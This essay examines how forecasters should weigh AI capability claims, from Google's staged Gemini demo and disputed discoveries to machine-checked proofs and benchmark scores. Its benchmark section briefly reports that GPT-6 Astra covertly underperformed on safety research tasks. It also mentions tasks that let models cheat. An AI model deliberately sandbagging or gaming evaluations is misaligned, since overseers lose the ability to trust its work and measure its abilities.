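In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws, makes hand gestures and performs a coin trick while Gemini comments aloud, seemingly live. The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, reported that there was no voice interaction and that the exchange did not happen in real time. A Google spokesperson quoted by Assembly said that staff had filmed the footage first, then given Gemini still frames from it with typed prompts.

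*Google's Multimodal Challenger* reports that Gemini had replied in text and that the video left out some of the prompts. In the video, for example, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors just by watching. But Google's blog post about making the video shows that Gemini received pictures of all three hand positions together, with a hint that the person was playing a game.

Google had disclosed some of the editing. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) notes that, on a second look, the opening text mentions "a series of images". A footnote quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers. An ordinary viewer would not have learned from either that the spoken conversation never happened. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president,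 nevertheless insisted at a conference that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real.

Hsiao's defence covers what Gemini could say about a picture, but not the more impressive feat of following a scene as it unfolds. A system that watches live has to decide for itself which moments matter, whereas somebody at Google had already done that by choosing the frames. The demo therefore showed only that Gemini could answer typed questions about images, and The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4 was already known to do this. A forecaster who had kept up with GPT-4 had little reason to change their AI timelines.

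In December 2024 both Google and OpenAI released systems that could take in live video and answer by voice. Google's 2023 demonstration video had misrepresented what Gemini could do at the time, but it gave a reasonable picture of what was about a year away. Viewers could not have known from the video whether those abilities would take one year or five to arrive.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

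The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the Erdős problems and marks each as open or solved. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Weil deleted his post, but Olson (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

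On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers Bloom had missed, and Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", as The Decoder reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Describing problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved" made GPT-5's literature search sound like original mathematics, though its output had not changed. Anyone familiar with the list had reason to be careful, because its labels were often out of date. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them only because someone rediscovered or checked an older solution. A good search tool could be expected to find existing solutions to several more.

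The episode contained almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 could produce new proofs, but after the correction some people took it as a sign of weakness. Olson described GPT-5 as having scraped answers off the internet and treated the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". But finding an obscure proof under different terminology is useful research work, and not being the first to prove a theorem is different from failing to prove it. Over the following months, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, still mostly by searching the literature. In May 2026, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, an OpenAI model produced an original disproof of a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946.

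### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude was searching for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search was run. The team wrote one research brief and pointed Claude at a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

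In one report on viruses that infect bacteria, an agent found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing, also has a row of repeats. Anthropic's scientists then showed in laboratory tests that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the reverse transcriptase is active, and they don't know what the system does.

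Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, an October CNN story carried by Scripps News, University of Minnesota biologist Aaron Engelhart found the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the enzymes were not new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, sets out Mestre's case:

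- Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and the Copenhagen team identified the neighbouring RNA repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.
- The team had not published this work, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of a dissertation and a manuscript that described it.
- Claude's agents supported their finding with data from a 2022 experiment that the Copenhagen team had also analysed and discussed with Claude.

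The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in the Copenhagen research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, confirmed that many people in the field already knew about the enzymes.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking it. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had known more beforehand and directed the work more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports a stronger suspicion, that the scientists already knew of the sequences and used prepared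 data to steer the agents towards them. Mestre has no proof that Claude drew on the Copenhagen files, and nobody has publicly shown that the scientists steered the search.

Anthropic's scientists directed part of the work by choosing the enzyme family and supplying five example enzymes. According to The Irish Times, they did not describe their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and described AI agents as very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit because they were given a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

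For a forecaster, whether the agents reached the finding independently matters more than who reached it first. If they did, Mestre's earlier work makes the finding less novel but doesn't count against the agents' ability. Their singling out something a specialist had considered worth years of study would even be reassuring. If the brief or the training data had pointed them to it, they would only have found an already described pattern in a very large database.

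*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) offers two kinds of evidence for Claude's independence. The session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and the researchers found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it likely that the model saw the pattern, but it doesn't rule out help, since a model told to look for repeats would presumably produce the same signals. Publishing the brief and the full transcripts would answer most questions about steering. Anthropic could also address concerns about the training data by running the same search on enzyme families that no user has discussed with Claude.

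The report discloses more about its attempts than most showcases do, giving totals of 949 sessions and 19 reports. But readers also need to know how many of the other 18 reports held up and how many searches came to nothing. Anthropic called this one of its first research programmes, so there were others. On present evidence, agents can probably search a huge database unattended for most of a day and return with at least one lead that experts want to follow up. That would be a notable step towards automating research even if the system they found turns out not to edit genes.

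### Selected failures

Screenshots of an AI system making a silly mistake are selected examples too. If a model gets one question in a thousand wrong and people ask it a million questions a day, it makes a thousand mistakes a day. That gives people plenty of mistakes to post on social media, where they rarely post any of the 999,000 correct answers.

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published one of the best-known collections of AI failures, an article about GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In another, someone needs to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

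Marcus and Davis also put their full set of 157 tests online. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were essentially meaningless. They had written the questions to be hard and had tried them out on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded the questions it answered sensibly and kept no record of them. The total therefore omits an unknown number of successes, much as a polished demo omits failures. The warning made the examples more useful, as OpenAI's "ten tries" did.

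The list was good evidence that GPT-3 often went wrong about everyday situations, but weak evidence about what larger or differently trained models would do. Today's leading models have little trouble with short problems of this sort. Their answers to the original juice question prove little, because people have discussed it online since 2020 and it is very likely in the training data. Asking a newly written variant 20 times would be a fairer test. The same check works for a mistake that has just gone viral, and it often takes only a few minutes.

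### From an example to a count

An accurately described example shows that an output is possible. Finding out how often a system succeeds, on how wide a range of tasks and at what cost, requires testing it on a fixed set of tasks and counting the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom argued that AI's recent solutions to open problems fell short of a systematic study, and in *FrontierMath Erdős* they ran one using problems from Bloom's website. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, choosing them for their interest and difficulty. Each model worked on all 68 without help, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

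GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Either solution would have made an impressive announcement by itself. Counting the 66 failures as well gives a success rate and a total cost of at most $20,400, or about $10,200 for each problem solved. The 3% probably understates how often GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded on problems drawn at random from the open list of a year earlier, because AI tools had already helped to clear many problems from the list and Bloom then chose difficult ones from those that were left.

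## Mathematical results, from the Olympiad to open problems

A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing where it came from. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, whether a model wrote the proof alone, a person wrote half of it, or the model failed a thousand times first. Few AI showcases can be checked this way. Viewers of Google's Gemini video, for example, could not tell from the video what input Gemini had actually received.

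Computers now do much of the checking, often using Lean, the language that Adamczewski and Bloom required for the Erdős problems. Lean can't check whether the theorem at the top of the file matches the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained. People still have to read that statement and look for extra assumptions, but this takes much less work than reading the proof. In November 2026, two tools compared the theorem in a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean community certified the proof in a day.

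A Lean file can also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thought that the Lean code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two. The mismatch hardly matters to a forecaster, because a machine-checked solution exists either way.

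Without a machine check, outsiders must again trust the company. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense, but it kept the 1,147-page argument private while five physicists examined it. When a checked proof is public, the remaining doubts are about how people and machines produced it and how far the ability extends.

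### The 2025 Olympiad

Before the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote down what it would infer from each possible result. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, had already solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad with help from a geometry program. General-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format.

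| Possible result in 2025 | What Epoch said it would mean | Epoch's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | Perhaps nothing new, if the problems happened to suit it | 70% |
| A language model solves three problems, for bronze or silver | Continued progress at writing proofs | 60% |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | At least a leap in proof-writing; if creative, a new ability that might extend beyond mathematics | 5% |

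Epoch expected the medals to be a poor signal, because the gold cutoff depends on how well the human contestants do and different problems are hard for AI systems. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost no contestant solved, by repeatedly applying the given condition in a long and tedious case analysis. It had failed on two problems that required a new idea. Epoch cared most about whether AI could come up with new ideas, because that bears on how far AI can go beyond its training data and therefore on whether breakthroughs in other fields are likely.

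Experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved Olympiad problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6, scoring 35 of 42 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that OpenAI's model worked within the contestants' time limits, without internet or other tools, and that three former Olympiad medallists graded its answers. OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem. Prediction markets, which used slightly stricter rules, had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of the year below 20%.

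Problem 3 was among the five, so an event Epoch had given a 5% chance had happened. Yet Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued three weeks later that little could be learned from the contest. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. A problem rated between 30 and 45 could have shown whether the new models had moved ahead, but the contest didn't include one.

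The solutions themselves supported the same conclusion. Problem 3 becomes manageable once a contestant takes the obvious step of substituting prime numbers into the given condition, and the models did that. On problem 1, the easiest for people, the models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. No AI system even found the right answer to problem 6.

This was a weaker reading than Epoch had committed to in July, when it wrote that a solution to problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. In August it called the solved problems incremental progress. The difficulty ratings support the change, even though Epoch made it after seeing the results. Only once in the previous 25 contests had five of the six problems been this easy, so much of the surprise came from the problem set rather than the models. Epoch had mistakenly used a problem's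 position in the contest as a stand-in for its difficulty. It would not have needed to reinterpret a prediction about "any problem that Chen rates 35 or higher."

Epoch did credit the models with a gain in reliability. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and all five of its proofs were free of logical gaps. A model with an independent 50% chance on each of those problems would get all five right about 3% of the time, while one with a 90% chance on each would do so 59% of the time. The testing project MathArena ran the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro four times on each problem. In every run, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by judging them against each other. The best of the four runs fully solved only problem 3 and earned partial credit on two others. The gold-medal models wrote in ordinary language, where no program could check their proofs, so they had probably become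 much better at recognising a bad argument.

How much the medals should have changed someone's view also depended on what they already knew. People who thought AI couldn't solve Olympiad problems at all had good reason to change their minds, as Epoch acknowledged, but those who had followed Deep Think since May had much less reason to.

### From contests to research

In the caution that Willison relayed that July, Daniel Litt doubted that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in clear view. Litt also listed, without claiming certainty, some likely obstacles to autonomous research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt wrote that many of them also kept AI from doing many ordinary jobs. Some or all of the obstacles, Litt added, might be overcome soon, or might have been already.

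The Riemann hypothesis remained unproved for another 16 months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the geometry result mentioned earlier. Ten more major results followed in August, Navier–Stokes in September, and several hundred results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Litt lost an even-odds bet on the question, made in December 2024.

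These events don't make the medal better evidence than it was in July 2025. The same two models would have solved the same five problems even if progress had stopped that month, so Epoch's argument stands. Some readers may have inferred that little progress was coming because the medal revealed little, and the events do count against that inference. An uninformative result shouldn't change a forecast. Litt's statement was also sound, provided that readers remembered the part about obstacles falling soon.

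In hindsight, Epoch may have understated the gain in reliability. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, writing the argument in ordinary language first and in Lean a day later. A long proof like this needs hundreds of consecutive steps without a fatal error, and a model that can't detect its own bad arguments would rarely finish one.

### Four proofs from autumn 2026

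The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, holds that waves can focus very intensely only briefly, so that at a typical moment a wave is much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya and restriction conjectures. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese report that summarises OpenAI's statement, says the key was a new auxiliary differential equation. It dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to 19 October, but does not give the number of attempts or the cost.

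On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient ways to compute large determinants, but the theorem establishes that no method built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the companies worked independently and that Anthropic's proof passed three separate checking programs. Because two companies proved the same theorem, it is less likely that one team's private guidance explains the result.

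According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, and the company said at release that no human mathematician had checked it. That statement is useful to forecasters because people are unlikely to have repaired steps in a proof that no mathematician had checked, although they could still have suggested an approach at the start.

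OpenAI had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis set a limit on how fast any algorithm could decide whether a logical formula can be made true, and hundreds of papers had relied on it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had a written proof on 16 October and a Lean version the next day. The company then invited three specialists to lead the work of checking and explaining the result, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis. They joined after the Lean check, so they can't have helped the model find the proof.

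The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known set called the trivial zeros, lie on a single line. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* recounts that Alpöge described proving the hypothesis as a dream on Turkish television in 2014. The work with Claude took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

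Alpöge gave an unusually detailed account of what each of them, Alpöge and Claude, contributed. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique that resembles calculus and has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered the work towards replacing Stepanov's technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Alpöge is not yet expert in the parts Claude contributed.

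That last admission is good evidence about Claude's share of the work, since Alpöge can hardly have supplied steps he doesn't yet understand. But only a strong number theorist could have given the early guidance, which may have played the same role as the byte suggestion in Papailiopoulos's experiment. So the most famous of the four results also has the clearest human contribution.

| Result | What people did | Attempts and cost | How the problem was chosen |
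|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Outside experts advised on the release | None reported | Not reported |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | No mathematician had checked the proof at release | None reported | Not reported |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Outside experts agreed to lead its checking and explanation afterwards | None reported | Not reported |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude throughout | About six weeks; no computing cost reported | Alpöge's ambition for over a decade |

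None of the four gives a success rate, which is why the third column has gaps. The Riemann hypothesis does avoid one form of selection, in which a company announces whichever old problem its model happened to solve. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had named the hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

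### How many problems the models tried

The best count comes from the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which included 722 manuscripts in 372 families. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that one internal model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. That instruction contains no mathematics, so it isn't a hint.

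Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This figure is rough because one family can cover several problems and some of the results are partial progress. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the company used about 32 hours of such thinking for every family of results. A forecaster can compare these figures with the next model's results on a similar list, but can't make such a comparison with the Riemann proof.

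About 42% of the manuscripts' principal results came with formal proofs, according to therandomarchivist's *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

OpenAI had disclosed much less two months earlier, in August, when it announced ten results from a version of its Astra model. It said that finding the solutions had used about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't say how many, an omission that eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the missing denominator.

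Alpöge reported that a public Claude model reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Whoever ran the test already knew a model could solve these problems, so half isn't a fair estimate of the model's success rate. But the result suggests that the ability had existed for some time before anyone used it. The date of a mathematical announcement depends partly on when someone thought to pose the problem and was willing to pay for the answer.

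Costs also vary enormously. The Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A proof at that price shows that a machine can do the work, but it is little evidence of how soon ordinary researchers could afford to use one the same way.

Mathematicians have pressed for better disclosure. An advisory group that OpenAI set up drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community for its recommendations, which appear in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If companies did so anyway, it wanted them to publish promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI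 shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The October release did much of this.

Other projects keep fuller records. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written and linked the prompts and transcripts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Readers can use such a record to find out who had the key idea, but not how many other problems someone tried. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems where each model gets four runs at every problem, with a fixed output budget of a million tokens per run, so the record includes failures.

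### Does the ability extend beyond mathematics?

Litt's list of obstacles helps with this question, because Litt thought that the same obstacles held AI back in many jobs. Long context, long-term planning and consistency are no longer the barriers they seemed in 2025, at least in mathematics. A model that can keep a research-length argument consistent has presumably gained an ability that would help with a legal case or an engineering design. Success in mathematics barely tests the other two obstacles, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, because Lean gives a model a clear reward on any problem that someone can state precisely, and a model can generate unlimited practice material.

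The training methods are a second reason to expect transfer. OpenAI described its 2025 Olympiad model as a general reasoning system, not one built for the contest. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a ten-hour programming competition. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI itself.

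Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that a computer can score quickly, such as making a program run faster, and weaker for new training methods. Lean can reject a bad proof quickly and with little computing power. Testing whether a training method works on a large model may take weeks and a lot of hardware, so no company could try 4,000 training methods to find 372 that work.

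Mathematics, however, is unusually convenient for current training. Its answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In June 2026 more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, which objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning, as Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports. The declaration also warned that AI produces plausible but unreliable proofs. Machine checking has since addressed much of the concern about unreliable proofs, but not the objection to using mathematical tasks to measure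 general reasoning.

Epoch hoped in 2025 that creative solutions would help settle the matter, and by late 2026 there were some candidates. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combined many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together before. The proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as completely different. If that impression lasts, it will be hard to argue that these models only recombine known techniques. Some of the originality may still be Alpöge's, though, and original ideas are easier to keep in a field with a perfect checker than in other fields.

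AI agents did badly in one direct test outside mathematics. In a July 2026 preprint described in R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*, researchers gave agents six days, thousands of dollars and the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs and backtracked poorly when an approach failed. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the agents predate the models that produced the autumn proofs. Still, the agents failed where Litt's point about unclear rewards would lead one to expect.

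A forecaster may be unsure whether the skills that models gained in mathematics will soon carry over to work without clear answers or stay mostly in fields where a computer can check the output. The proofs of autumn 2026 are about equally likely in either case, so they do little to settle the question, however astonishing they are. They should still bring forward the expected date of milestones that consist mainly of checkable work. For a milestone that also requires choosing research directions or managing a company, another study like July's preprint, with the newest models and 20 questions instead of two, would be more useful evidence than a proof of another famous theorem.

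## Benchmark scores and time horizons

A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds, which a showcase leaves out. Because every model takes the same test under the same rules, forecasters can track the success rate over time. It is harder to know whether the test can still measure further progress, and whether a higher score means a system has become better at anything people want done.

### Tests that run out of room

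Systems saturate a benchmark when they score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this through MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 with questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, then GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together added less than four points. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Progress measured by MMLU alone almost stopped after 2023, while the models kept improving at other things.

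Scores are rising faster on its successor, Humanity's Last Exam, for which specialists in more than 100 subjects wrote the hardest questions they could. Leading systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% later that year, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). By April 2026, the best score Lee could find was 44.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, and the tools may account for part of the increase.

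Scores also rose quickly on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4, then its hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

A rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is evidence of rapid progress, but the 5% is less informative because designers want new tests to be hard for current models, so most benchmarks start near zero whatever the state of the field. Once scores approach 100%, a benchmark also can't distinguish a model that barely reached that level from one that would have passed a much harder test.

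### Scores that mislead

By 2018, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. The benchmark had weak construct validity, meaning it did not measure the ability people thought it measured.

Current training methods can widen that gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts and is easiest to use when a program can grade them. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can grade, so scores can rise faster than ability at work that needs a human judge. Bengio and colleagues add that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use.

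On the software benchmark SWE-bench, a model solves a problem if its change to an open-source project passes automatic tests. The people who maintain such projects also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. They rejected about half of the changes that had passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that share applied to a model that scored 70%, maintainers would accept its work on only about 35% of the problems.

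The rejection of half of the passing changes calls for a large correction to the benchmark scores, but it doesn't make those changes worthless. Some may need only ten minutes of tidying. Maintainers also reject human contributions, so the rejection rate should be compared with the rate for human changes that pass the same tests. Forecasters also need to know whether the rate is stable. If it stays at half every year, benchmark scores exaggerate the level of ability but still show roughly how fast it is growing. If models learn to satisfy tests at the expense of good code, the rejection rate will rise and the scores will exaggerate the growth too.

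Another common worry is that models have seen the answers in training, though people can raise it too quickly. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about 15% are public. When METR excluded the public ones, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination would produce such a drop, but almost all of it came from a few machine-learning optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such problems elsewhere too. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

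Scores can also be too low. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which are much tighter limits than a working programmer would accept. The choice of testing software also affects results. When METR ran the same models on the same tasks under an older and a newer system, the time-horizon estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher under the newer one (164 minutes, against 122), while GPT-4o's was lower (6.0 minutes, against 9.2). Random variation between runs explains some of this, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the older system. Defective tasks can distort scores too. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and altered 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors and opportunities for models to cheat.

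A model may even hold back, since OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research tasks.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks that fill up within two years can't support a long trend unless somebody joins them together. Epoch AI does this with a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematical ability:

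chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

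Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a is 1 for both benchmarks. Under the formula, the hard benchmark's difficulty is then 2.8 units higher than the easy one's. If a second model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts that it would score about 94% on the easy one. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

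The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It also tracks METR's results. Among the models METR has measured, five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026.

These correlations could arise without a single general ability. AI companies enlarge their models, improve the data and lengthen the training in the same years, so even unrelated abilities would improve together, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase between the ages of four and fourteen. A better test of generality compares models of the same date, or uses tasks unlike those in the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra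 roughly tie at the top of the ECI, yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the office work, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A high index score is good evidence that a model will do well on similar benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it will do well in a job.

In April 2026 Epoch AI used the ECI and three other measures to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before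 reasoning models appeared.

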